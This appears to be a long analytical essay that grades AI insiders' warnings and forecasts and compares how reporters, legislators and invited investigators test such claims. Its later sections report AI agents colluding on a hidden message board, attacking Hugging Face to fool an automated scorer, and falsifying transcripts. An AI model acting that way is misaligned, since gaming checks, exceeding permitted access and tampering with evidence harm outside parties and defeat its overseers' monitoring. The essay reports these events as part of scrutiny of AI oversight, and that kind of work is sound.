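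Companies are more likely to hold back models they find dangerous, which can make insiders' warnings look less accurate than they were. Suppose insiders warn about ten models and are right about five. The companies hold back four of the five dangerous models and one of the five safe ones. Outsiders can then check only the warnings about the five released models, and they find one justified, a rate of 20% when the true rate is 50%. The most accurate warnings may be the hardest to check, because companies acted on them by holding back the models.

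Company records have gaps too, so a claim that doesn't appear in a company's incident report may still be true. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, OpenAI acknowledged some incidents involving its agents only after outsiders had reported them.

### Fifteen claims

The table scores claims from eight cases. Some speakers were still employees when they spoke and others had left.

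| Claim | Speaker and date | Kind | Later record | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Q* project could solve some maths problems | Unnamed source, Nov 2023 | Capability | OpenAI's o1 model, Sept 2024 | Right |
| Researchers wrote to the board about it | Two unnamed sources, Nov 2023 | Event | Other unnamed sources denied that the board got a letter | Disputed |
| The letter contributed to Altman's firing | The same two sources | Event | Findings of the WilmerHale review | Probably wrong |
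| The discovery could threaten humanity | The researchers, according to the same sources | Danger | No specific danger or date | Too vague |
| Microsoft tested an OpenAI model in India without safety board approval | Daniel Kokotajlo, June 2024 | Event | Microsoft denied it, then confirmed it | Right |
| AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2027 | Kokotajlo, June 2024 | Date | The deadline has not passed | Open |
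| AI has a 70% chance of destroying or catastrophically harming humanity | Kokotajlo, June 2024 | Danger | No date | Too vague |
| It is "strikingly plausible" that models will do an AI researcher's work by 2027 | Leopold Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | Date | No probability | Too vague |
| On trend, OpenAI's yearly revenue rate would reach $10 billion by early 2025 | Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | Date | It got there in June 2025 | Wrong by a few months |
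| o1 reached gold-medal level in a programming contest | William Saunders, Sept 2024 | Capability | True only under much looser rules | Wrong |
| AGI could plausibly arrive in as little as three years | Saunders, Sept 2024 | Date | No probability | Too vague |
| Orion was a smaller advance than GPT-4 had been | OpenAI employees, Nov 2024 | Capability | GPT-4.5, Feb 2025 | Right |
| AI 2027's numerical forecasts for 2025 | Kokotajlo and four co-authors, April 2025 | Date | Progress at about 65% of the forecast pace | Wrong, too early |
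| OpenAI had sharply shortened its safety tests | Eight unnamed people, April 2025 | Event | OpenAI accepted that testing took less time | Right |
| OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly in tests | Two employees, before July 2026 | Event | OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face attack | Right |

Some of these grades are debatable, and other graders would split the claims differently.

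### Q* and the letter to the board

Within days of Altman's firing, Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) reported that, according to two people, several OpenAI researchers had written to the board about a discovery that could threaten humanity. One of the two said a project called Q* had solved maths problems at grade-school level, using vast computing resources. That made researchers optimistic about it, because a maths problem has one right answer and solving it seems to require reasoning. Reuters had not seen the letter, could not verify what Q* could do, and got no reply from the researchers who wrote it.

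Later evidence supports the claim about maths. Reuters reported in July 2024 that OpenAI's reasoning project Strawberry had formerly been called Q*. That September OpenAI released o1, which works through a problem in steps before it answers. OpenAI said o1 had solved 83% of the problems on a qualifying exam for the International Mathematics Olympiad, compared with 13% for its earlier model GPT-4o. The link between Q* and o1 depends on unnamed sources, but it fits what both could do.

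The letter is still in dispute. One of Reuters' sources said OpenAI had acknowledged the letter in a message to staff. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the message, from Mira Murati, only alerted staff to certain media stories without commenting on their accuracy. 9to5Mac quoted a source who told The Verge that the board never received such a letter and that research progress played no part in the firing. AllSides' *OpenAI Board Never Received Warning Letter About AI Breakthrough* (2023) summarised a report in The Messenger, in which two people familiar with the board's thinking also said the board received no letter and that it was unclear whether anyone had written one. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers reportedly warned internally about breakthrough AI discovery "Q-Star"* noted that The Information had reported the breakthrough but not the letter.

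These accounts can be reconciled if researchers wrote a letter that never reached the directors. But that would not support the claim that the letter helped cause the firing. WilmerHale, which could question the directors, found that they had not fired Altman over safety or the pace of development, and Helen Toner later testified that the cause was his behaviour.

Reuters' sources did not say what danger the researchers saw. Two people familiar with the project told The Atlantic they doubted it was the kind of breakthrough that would inspire existential dread. The public has since used o1 and its successors for two years without a catastrophe, which counts against anyone who thought disaster was close. But a researcher who meant that better reasoning would eventually make AI harder to control can still claim to be right. The claim fits both readings, so it is too vague to grade.

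### Microsoft's test in India

Much of Kokotajlo's account of the Bing test came from colleagues. Microsoft's spokesman denied that any OpenAI model was involved. He added that Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, and that a predecessor of the safety board had approved it (Star-Advertiser).

Later that month Microsoft reversed itself. According to thezvi, the company confirmed to The New York Times that it had tested the early version of Bing in India without the board's approval. Kevin Roose, the Times reporter on the story, called such a public retreat very rare. He thought some people at Microsoft had not known what the company had done, or had not wanted to say.

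An outsider could have found traces of the test more than a year earlier. Fortune (2023) reported in February that Ben Schmidt, of the data company Nomic, had found a complaint on Microsoft's website, apparently from November 2022, that seemed to describe the same odd chatbot behaviour American users were just discovering. But Microsoft told Semafor that month that its Indian tests had begun in late 2020 with "earlier models". The complaint therefore confirmed that Microsoft had run tests but did not show which model it had used, which was the point Microsoft later disputed.

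The fourth part of Kokotajlo's account, that the safety board did nothing once it found out, has some support. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarised an April 2026 investigation by The New Yorker, which reported that the director Tasha McCauley learned of the test informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, described the episode as "kind of completely ignored". Madhyamam wrongly dates Microsoft's confirmation to after this investigation, since thezvi had reported it in June 2024.

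This case counts against the earlier advice about company replies. With the invented figures given there, a specific denial lowers a 50% belief in an allegation to 11%. A listener who applied them to Kokotajlo's allegation in June 2024 would have been badly wrong. Those figures assumed that a company would specifically deny a true allegation only 5% of the time. If spokesmen are often misinformed, the rate may be closer to 15%, and the belief falls only to 27%. Listeners should ask how a spokesman knows something, just as they would ask an insider.

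Kokotajlo's case also shows that second-hand testimony can be good evidence. He had made clear which parts he had only heard from others, and that care was a reason to trust him.

### Orion and GPT-4.5

In November 2024 The Information reported that some OpenAI employees were disappointed by Orion, the company's next large model. It was better than GPT-4, but the improvement was smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and it might not beat earlier models at tasks such as coding. Bloomberg reported a few days later that Orion had fallen short of the company's hopes.

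This claim was unusually easy to check, because in February 2025 Altman identified Orion as the model that OpenAI would release as GPT-4.5. When it came out that month, he warned users that it would not "crush benchmarks". In a test OpenAI reported, GPT-4.5 fixed 38% of a set of real software faults and GPT-4o fixed 31%. The smaller o3-mini, which reasons in steps as o1 does, fixed 61%. So the employees were right about the size of the advance and slightly too pessimistic about coding. They may have been right about coding too when they spoke, since OpenAI had several more months to improve the model.

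Many readers concluded that AI progress was stalling, which went well beyond what the employees had claimed. METR estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. By its 2026 figures, that length was about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, although METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks. The employees' disappointment was good evidence about the one model they had used but poor evidence about the whole field.

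### Forecasts by former OpenAI staff

William Saunders, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told a Senate subcommittee on 17 September 2024 that AGI could plausibly arrive in as little as three years. As evidence, he said o1, which OpenAI had announced five days earlier, had gone from failing to qualify for an international programming contest to winning a gold medal.

OpenAI's announcement contradicts the second statement. A version of o1 with extra training in programming ranked in the 49th percentile under the human competitors' rules, with 50 submissions per problem. It passed the gold-medal mark only when OpenAI allowed it 10,000 submissions per problem. Saunders had left the company that February, so he presumably learned about the result from the public announcement. OpenAI reported a gold-medal score under the normal limit in August 2025, so he was wrong about the timing, but not by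 much.

He also told the senators that for long periods hundreds of OpenAI's engineers could have bypassed its access controls and stolen GPT-4. This claim is not in the table because no published record confirms or refutes it. Later findings make it more plausible. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times investigation reprinted by DT Next, reports that in July 2026 the security firm Hacktron told OpenAI it had broken into the company's systems and could have read employees' internal messages. But Hacktron found a different weakness in a different year, and it attacked from outside the company.

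Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay of forecasts, in June 2024, two months after OpenAI fired him. One forecast was specific enough to check. OpenAI's revenue had been doubling about every six months, and he calculated that if the trend held, it would reach a rate of $10 billion a year by late 2024 or early 2025. OpenAI reached that rate in June 2025, a few months late. That is close for a forecast of rapid growth, and he needed only press reports to make it.

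His main forecast was that models would be able to do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. The evidence so far is mixed. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February, though it used its own models for the ratings. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

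Forecasters also mean different things by AGI. OpenAI defines it as autonomous systems that surpass humans in most economically valuable tasks, according to Reuters. Kokotajlo has described it as AI that is generally smarter than humans, which is a stricter standard. Aschenbrenner's standard, an AI that can do the work of an AI researcher, is narrower than either. A model could meet one definition in 2027 and fail the other two, so a grader needs to record which one each forecaster used.

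Their three forecasts of 2027 should also count for little more than one. All three left OpenAI in 2024, and Saunders and Aschenbrenner had worked on the same safety team. By Aschenbrenner's account, which thezvi summarised, the only line OpenAI called confidential in the document he shared was about planning for AGI in 2027 or 2028, which was the team's publicly stated mission. So the date was a working assumption in their office.

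In April 2025 Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario with numerical forecasts. In early 2026 they graded the part that covered 2025 and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. For example, they had expected AI agents to score 85% on a test of fixing software bugs by mid-2025, but the best published scores that August were about 75%. They found that most of their other predictions were on track.

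In the scenario, AI surpasses the best human programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, it would take about 35 months, which moves the date to around March 2028. This is only an illustration, since the pace may change. The 65% figure is believable because the authors graded themselves and had an obvious interest in a better result. Their judgement that the other predictions were "on track" needs an outside check, because it leaves more room for interpretation.

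Inside access may also explain less of Kokotajlo's forecasting skill than people assume. He wrote his first well-known forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in 2021, before he joined OpenAI, and many readers later found it unusually accurate. According to the Star-Advertiser, in his previous job he expected AGI around 2050, then moved the date earlier after seeing how fast AI was improving. By 2024, outsiders could also see much of that improvement.

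### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

Two OpenAI employees emailed executives months before the company's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. According to DT Next, they worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. Executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees said the company added no security measures. The Times had seen the messages, so readers don't have to rely on the employees' memory or honesty to know that the messages exist. The newspaper is suing OpenAI over copyright, which could affect which stories it runs but is unlikely to have affected the text of the emails.

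OpenAI's own report on the attack supports the employees. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reported that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* (Metz and Stone) quotes the company's admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". An independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, later found evidence that the agents had been probing Hugging Face as early as 13 May. At the end of October, OpenAI said that its new monitors, run on a replay of the attack, had raised an alarm more than 30 hours ahead (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). That suggests better monitoring could have helped, although it is easier to build a monitor that catches an attack when engineers already know what happened.

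Twenty House Democrats repeated the employees' story in a letter to Altman on 29 October. They cited the Times, so the letter does not corroborate the story. The lawmakers did add that OpenAI's 31 August reply to an earlier letter had not mentioned the warnings.

The Times published the story after the attack, when reporters had good reason to look for people who had seen it coming. Suppose a company's staff send executives 50 warnings a year about different weaknesses, and an accident follows one of them. Reporters will find that warning, and the insiders will seem to have foreseen the accident, even though none followed the other 49. This problem matters less for the two employees' claims, because nothing in the Times' account of the emails suggests that they predicted an attack. They complained at the time about monitoring, which was inadequate whether or not an attack followed.

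The eight people who told the Financial Times in 2025 that OpenAI had shortened its safety tests had made a similar complaint, and they blamed pressure from competitors. According to Keegan, in *FT*, OpenAI said that efficiencies and automation had reduced the testing time. OpenAI therefore accepted that the tests were shorter but disputed the reason. The grade of "right" in the table covers only the claim that the tests were shorter.

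### Which kinds of claim held up

| Kind | Right | Wrong | Disputed or open | Too vague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Capabilities | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dates | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Danger | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Insiders were most accurate about what companies had done and what models could already do. This is roughly what we would expect, since people at a company can see whether a test took place but, like everyone else, can only predict what will happen in 2027. The one wrong claim about an event concerned the directors' reasons, which the researchers' colleagues were poorly placed to know.

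Both wrong dates were too early. Two cases are weak evidence for a rule, but Saunders showed the same optimism about speed when he announced a gold medal eleven months before it was won. A listener has some reason to add time to an insider's forecast, but not much to dismiss its direction.

Neither of the claims about danger was specific enough to check. The attack on Hugging Face showed that AI agents can do real damage that their makers didn't intend, which supports the general worry, but it can't confirm a 70% chance of catastrophe with no date. Sometimes a release does test a warning. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, because it feared misuse. It released the full version that November and wrote that it had seen no strong evidence that the smaller versions had been misused. The company had probably overstated the danger, though its caution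 may have done it little harm. Blake Lemoine's claim that LaMDA was a person went much further beyond the evidence than OpenAI's warning did.

The sample is far too small to support an accuracy rate. An insider whose claims about events were right only half the time would still get at least three out of four right 31% of the time. The evidence that claims about events were more accurate than claims about dates is also weak. Three of the six graded claims of those two kinds were right, and if chance alone had decided which three, both claims about dates would have been wrong 20% of the time. Changing a single grade would also change the results. For example, the Bing test would count as disputed if Microsoft had stuck to its denial.

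Almost all the claims concern OpenAI, so the patterns in them may not hold for insiders at Anthropic, Google or Meta. Kokotajlo made or helped to make four of the 15, and journalists chose most of the others because they were dramatic. The sample still gives reason not to treat a company's denial as final, or a date given by a well-placed speaker as inside information.

A larger sample would have to start with claims that nobody can grade yet. In November 2026, for example, Jacob Coxon said that Anthropic planned to begin recursive self-improvement as early as 2027. A listener can write down that claim now, along with the evidence that would settle it. Because he described a plan, a 2026 internal Anthropic document setting out that schedule would make him right even if the company later dropped the plan. If Anthropic began in 2027 but had not planned to when he worked there, he would have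 been lucky, and the grader should record that he was lucky rather than right.

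## How journalists, legislators and investigators have weighed insiders

Reporters, lawmakers and safety investigators usually have to act on an insider's claim long before events show whether it was right. A newspaper can print the claim the same day, a legislature can call the insider to testify, and an investigator with access can read the logs.

### Newsroom rules for unnamed sources

The Associated Press (AP) and Reuters, two large news agencies, publish their rules on sources who won't give their names.

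| | AP | Reuters |
|---|---|---|
| Direct knowledge | The source must be reliable and in a position to have it | The source must have it, or represent an authority that does |
| Motive | The story must describe it when it is relevant | The reporter must weigh it, along with the source's position and track record |
| Second source | Normally required | Preferred, and a story with a single unnamed source needs a supervisor's approval |
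| Reply | Reporters must make a real effort to reach anyone the story shows in a bad light | Reporters should talk to all sides of a dispute |

These rules largely overlap with the tests American courts use for police informants. The AP allows a single source if that person is authoritative and gives so much detail that the accuracy is beyond question, much as the U.S. Supreme Court once let a detailed tip make up for a missing explanation of how the informant knew. The AP accepts information from unnamed sources, but not opinions or speculation.

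Readers of the Financial Times' 2025 story about OpenAI's safety tests, for example, could see that it had eight sources, that one of them had tested the o3 model, and that OpenAI had responded. The sources' motives were harder to judge, but they mattered little once OpenAI accepted that testing took less time than before.

A story can be wrong even when the news outlet shows readers how it was checked. Reuters had two sources for its 2023 report on the letter to OpenAI's board and told readers that it had not seen the letter. The claim that the letter helped cause Sam Altman's firing was still probably wrong.

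Readers of the Axios report of November 2026 can't tell who saw what. Mills credited some of her sources with "direct knowledge of the implications of releasing these models", but nobody can have direct knowledge of the effects of a release that hasn't happened. Her sentence about models that hide their reasoning begins with "Researchers say" and ends with "sources say". The sources may have been those researchers or people repeating what the researchers had told them.

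Mills printed replies from both companies, but IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* pointed out that her report included no response from executives to the fear that they would put profit first. Anthropic's statement that it might hold back "even when it costs us" comes close to one.

Under the AP's rule, an editor might have cut the forecast that smarter models will trick their makers, because it is speculation. The employees' fear is harder to classify, because it is an opinion about executives, but the fact that employees hold it is information.

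Mills and her editors may well know what each source saw. A sentence such as "nine of these people had used the models and four had run the tests" would have let readers judge the sources too. But if only a dozen people ran those tests, even that sentence could help a company identify the four.

Readers should also consider the newspaper's interests. The New York Times is suing OpenAI, while the Wall Street Journal's owner, News Corp, has a content-licensing partnership with OpenAI, which the Journal discloses to its readers.

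### The Senate hearing of September 2024

On 17 September 2024 the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law held a hearing called "Oversight of AI: Insiders' Perspectives". The witnesses were Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member; William Saunders, formerly of OpenAI; Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google; and David Evan Harris, formerly of Meta. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, chaired the hearing, and Josh Hawley was the senior Republican. The two had proposed a licensing system for advanced AI a year earlier, and the senators' questions focused on remedies such as licensing, outside testing and protection for whistleblowers.

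All the witnesses had left the companies they were there to discuss. That let them speak more freely, but nobody on the panel could answer for their old employers. Saunders's mistaken claim about o1's gold medal went into the record along with his more serious claim that hundreds of engineers could have stolen GPT-4.

Hawley later co-sponsored Senator Grassley's whistleblower bill, and in September 2025 he and Blumenthal proposed a bill to have the government test advanced models for dangerous behaviour. Congress has passed neither. The hearing may have helped produce the bills, but both senators had wanted regulation before they heard the witnesses.

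### New York City's hearing under oath

The New York City Council held its own hearing on 5 October 2026, four weeks after Jacob Coxon left Anthropic. Officials from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had agreed to appear under oath, as Stan reported in *'These firms owe it to the public'* (2026), and the Council subpoenaed SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. SpaceXAI said it wanted to work with the city but would not attend. According to CBS News' *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing*, the city then began to pursue legal action. Enforcing a subpoena against a company that refuses to comply depends on a court and takes time.

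Dugan's Wall Street Journal report, reprinted in the Hindustan Times, quoted Coxon as saying that "on the current path" humanity was more likely than not to lose control to AI, and that this could end in extinction. Daniel Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, joined remotely. According to RTTNews (2026), Turner warned that America was building its own adversary, and Kokotajlo called for more transparency and slower development.

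An oath adds almost nothing to statements like these, because a witness can commit perjury by lying about a test result or a meeting, but hardly by giving a sincere forecast. The oath would have mattered more if Council members had asked the three what they had seen, when, and who else was there.

The companies' testimony also left questions unanswered. Council Speaker Julie Menin asked executives to put a number on the worst-case risk. Morgan Dwyer, OpenAI's head of policy development and operations, answered "I don't know", and added that a 1%, 10% or 20% chance of catastrophe would be equally unacceptable. Her answer is believable, since nobody has a reliable way to measure the risk. Asked about the researchers OpenAI had just fired, Dwyer said that she had not been involved and did not know whether sharing information was the reason. That may also be true, but a company that chooses its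 own witness can send someone who doesn't know the answer. A legislature can instead subpoena the person who made the decision, or the documents.

The Council was considering ten bills, including whistleblower protections and a city-run "kill switch" for AI. The insiders' warnings may persuade members that such laws matter, but they can't show whether a kill switch would work. Before the hearing, Menin said she would ask the companies about that. Engineers who run the systems are the right people to ask.

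### Evidence or symbol

A lawmaker uses an insider as evidence when the insider's account could change what the lawmaker does, and as a symbol when the lawmaker has already settled on a position and wants someone to represent it publicly. A simple test is to ask what the lawmaker would do differently if the insider turned out to be mistaken.

The two uses often appear in the same document. On 29 October, 20 House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas wrote to Altman about "your decision to fire apparent whistleblowers", a description OpenAI disputes. They asked him to promise not to fire staff who share safety information, and to keep the company's pause on its most capable models until independent oversight exists. Infobae reported that the pause ended on 1 October, so OpenAI may have already dropped it when they wrote.

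The lawmakers' 11 sets of questions were better than their opening. According to Constantin, they asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, why it was a firing offence, and whether OpenAI had dismissed others for raising concerns or talking to safety groups. Honest answers could have shown that the word "whistleblowers" was wrong. The lawmakers asked for a reply by 13 November, but they wrote as individual members and could not compel one. OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply.

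Casar responded to the Axios report by writing that the public deserved "to hear directly from these employees". He had agreed in September to sponsor the House version of Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to pause advanced AI development, so he already supported a pause before the report appeared. But his request was right, because the report lacks first-hand testimony. Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii used the report more as a symbol. He called it "absolutely indefensible" to wait until next year because, in IBTimes UK's summary, the risks were imminent and the alarm nearly universal. The concerns of two dozen people aren't enough to show that alarm is nearly universal.

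Senators had a firmer basis for the requests they made in September. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) reported that Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI two days after Coxon's announcement, and that Senator Chris Van Hollen asked the company to let federal cybersecurity agencies assess its models. The story linked the timing of both actions partly to Coxon, but both men cited the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI had admitted, so their requests would have been just as reasonable if Coxon had exaggerated everything. OpenAI's spokesman responded by citing the report the company had already published, but it was unclear who had checked that report.

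### What METR and Redwood could see

OpenAI had asked the non-profits METR and Redwood Research to examine part of the July attack. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, described six days of work at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and staff answered their questions. METR took no payment for the work.

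They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. OpenAI had already disclosed the board at a security conference on 5 August, so the findings confirmed that part of its account and added figures.

Their main correction concerned the motive for the attack. Many accounts had described it as an attempt to steal the answers to a hacking test. The transcripts showed that the agents could already produce answers and were mostly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. An employee who remembered the episode, or a reporter who interviewed one, could easily have got this wrong.

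As with the Facebook slides, readers need the conditions attached to these numbers. Wijk and colleagues wrote that more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack quickly joined in. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and the analysis covered only those that used the board. If it launched at least 20,000, the 700 attackers were at most 3.5% of them.

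Wijk and colleagues also found that the agents had tampered with some of the evidence, falsifying entries in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. All the falsification they found was small in scale, but they can't know how much they missed.

Findings can change when people use them to argue for a law. Brad Carson, a former congressman who now heads an AI policy group, wrote in *The people building the most powerful AI* (2026) that the agents had tried to erase their traces so that OpenAI's engineers would not know what they had done. In the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents were trying to deceive the automated scorer, not people. Carson's version is more frightening, and it would be stronger evidence that the models plot against their makers.

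### What they could not see

The investigation mostly covered 7 to 13 July. It excluded earlier incidents during training, the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, how OpenAI had investigated, and how it planned to prevent a repeat. Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller's later evidence that the agents had probed Hugging Face in May concerned a period the investigators had not been asked to study.

Their remit also did not cover whether OpenAI should have noticed sooner. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reported that OpenAI learned of its agents' role only about a week after the attack, when an internal alert on 19 July led its staff to the evidence. This account comes from OpenAI. It is believable because it embarrasses the company, but OpenAI alone decided how much embarrassing detail to include. Forlini noted that the company's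 report left out the instructions its researchers had given the agents.

Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before it came out, and checking its claims was not part of their job. OpenAI had drawn on their work for the report, so agreement between the two is not fully independent confirmation. Hugging Face's own account, published on 29 July with extracts from its systems, is a better second source because it came from the victim's records.

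OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. The investigators stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. Readers have to trust the three investigators on this, but the statement is specific enough that it would badly damage METR and Redwood if it proved false. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI for "extremely restrictive terms" and asked for the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has. The board is a US agency that investigates plane crashes and has the legal power to demand records.

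### Where the embedded evaluators stand

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with employee-like access, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Both companies have since begun doing so, on different terms.

| Evaluator | Work | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Reports that need no prior approval, with limited redactions |
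| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four months on whether models covertly work against their developers | Two reports, after OpenAI has asked for any redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement-learning run | Findings, after redaction |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks on the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Findings, but no results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Some findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

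Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR's team had started, and named SecureBio and Accenture as further evaluators. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic can redact customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model design. The arrangement is close to what Anthropic promised, but outsiders won't learn how well it works until METR publishes something Anthropic dislikes.

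OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November. Altman had promised "employee-like access", but Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the assessors can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and can freely interview only approved employees. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees at all. Tomek Korbak, one of the fired researchers, called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise". OpenAI replied that embedded assessment has no agreed standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

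thezvi made the more important criticism that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. METR had proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour, and OpenAI agreed to study one training run. In defence of the narrower plan, a team with six weeks and one subject may learn more about it than a team with access to everything and no clear question. Even so, if an insider alleges that managers overrode a test, none of these assessors has the job of finding out.

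Under its terms, Apollo Research can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally vouches for it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to vouch, Apollo may say so. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and makes assessors look for records, but it also lets the company block publication of first-hand testimony that left no record.

A refusal would still be evidence. Suppose an employee says that a monitor was switched off for a week, and readers think this is 50% likely. If OpenAI would refuse to vouch for the statement 60% of the time when it was true and 20% of the time when it was false, a refusal raises the probability to 75%. But readers can make that update only if Apollo can tell them what the statement was about. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) described the right to explain the limits of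 its work as an essential part of the agreement. The value of those explanations will depend on how much detail they may contain.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* outlined a study of how well OpenAI's tests detect deception and manipulation. Because Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, the public will learn least about the systems it has no other way to examine. OpenAI and Transluce plan to run a second assessment with wider access for about eight weeks in early 2027.

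### Speed, access, compulsion and error

| | Journalists | Legislators | Invited investigators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Hours to months | Four weeks from Coxon's resignation to the New York hearing, ten months from Altman's firing to the Senate's | Five weeks from OpenAI's admission to the METR and Redwood report |
| Access | Whoever will talk, and whatever they bring | Witnesses, letters and published reports | Logs, models and staff, as far as the company agrees |
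| Power to compel | None | Subpoenas, if a committee or council votes for them and a court enforces them | None |
| Penalty for error | Corrections, lost trust and sometimes a libel suit | Little beyond criticism and lost votes | Lost reputation, and perhaps no further invitations |

Invited investigators had by far the best evidence about what the agents did, but the company chose what they investigated. Journalists can pursue any question, though they depend on sources who have their own reasons for talking. Legislators could choose their subject and demand records, but the New York Council and the Senate subcommittee mostly collected statements.

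Journalists, investigators and legislators also have different incentives. Reporters risk losing a big story to a competitor, which encourages haste. Investigators who offend the host company may lose access, which encourages gentle wording, although METR removes one source of pressure by refusing payment. Members of Congress can't be sued for what they say in a hearing, so little stops them from repeating a weak claim.

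A state's lawyers can choose what to ask and compel answers. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported in November that California had sued OpenAI. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, said that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". OpenAI will contest this accusation. But if the case reaches discovery, California can ask for the test records, the employees' emails and sworn answers from the managers who received those emails. Elon Musk's lawyers could demand the same kinds of evidence, but they had little interest in safety tests.

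### Too ready to believe, or too slow to act

Some opponents of regulation think lawmakers give insiders too much credit, much as critics of California's SB 1047 thought fears of extinction carried too much weight. They have some grounds for this, since legislators tend to invite alarmed former employees and rarely invite colleagues who saw nothing wrong. The best headlines from a hearing also come from forecasts, the kind of claim on which insiders have the poorest record.

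Carson argues that Congress waits too long. He wants the law to require companies to report serious incidents and preserve the logs, and he wants auditors to have guaranteed access alongside government examiners. He points out that the METR and Redwood investigation took place at OpenAI's discretion and within limits the company set. Events since 2024 support his point about delay. A bipartisan Senate group recommended AI safeguards that year, and according to ABC News, Congress has done little to follow up.

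Both complaints can be right, because they concern different decisions. The $1 million inquiry in an earlier example was worth holding if the danger was more than 5% likely. If halting a company's training would cost $50 billion and would prevent $200 billion of harm should the danger be real, the halt is worthwhile only if the danger is more than 25% likely. If an insider's accusation raises the probability from 10% to 18%, lawmakers have ample reason to demand documents but not enough to order the halt.

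By that standard, lawmakers have been slow to take the easy step of requesting records. OpenAI's access records could probably have settled Saunders's claim about GPT-4, and a committee could have asked for them the week he testified.
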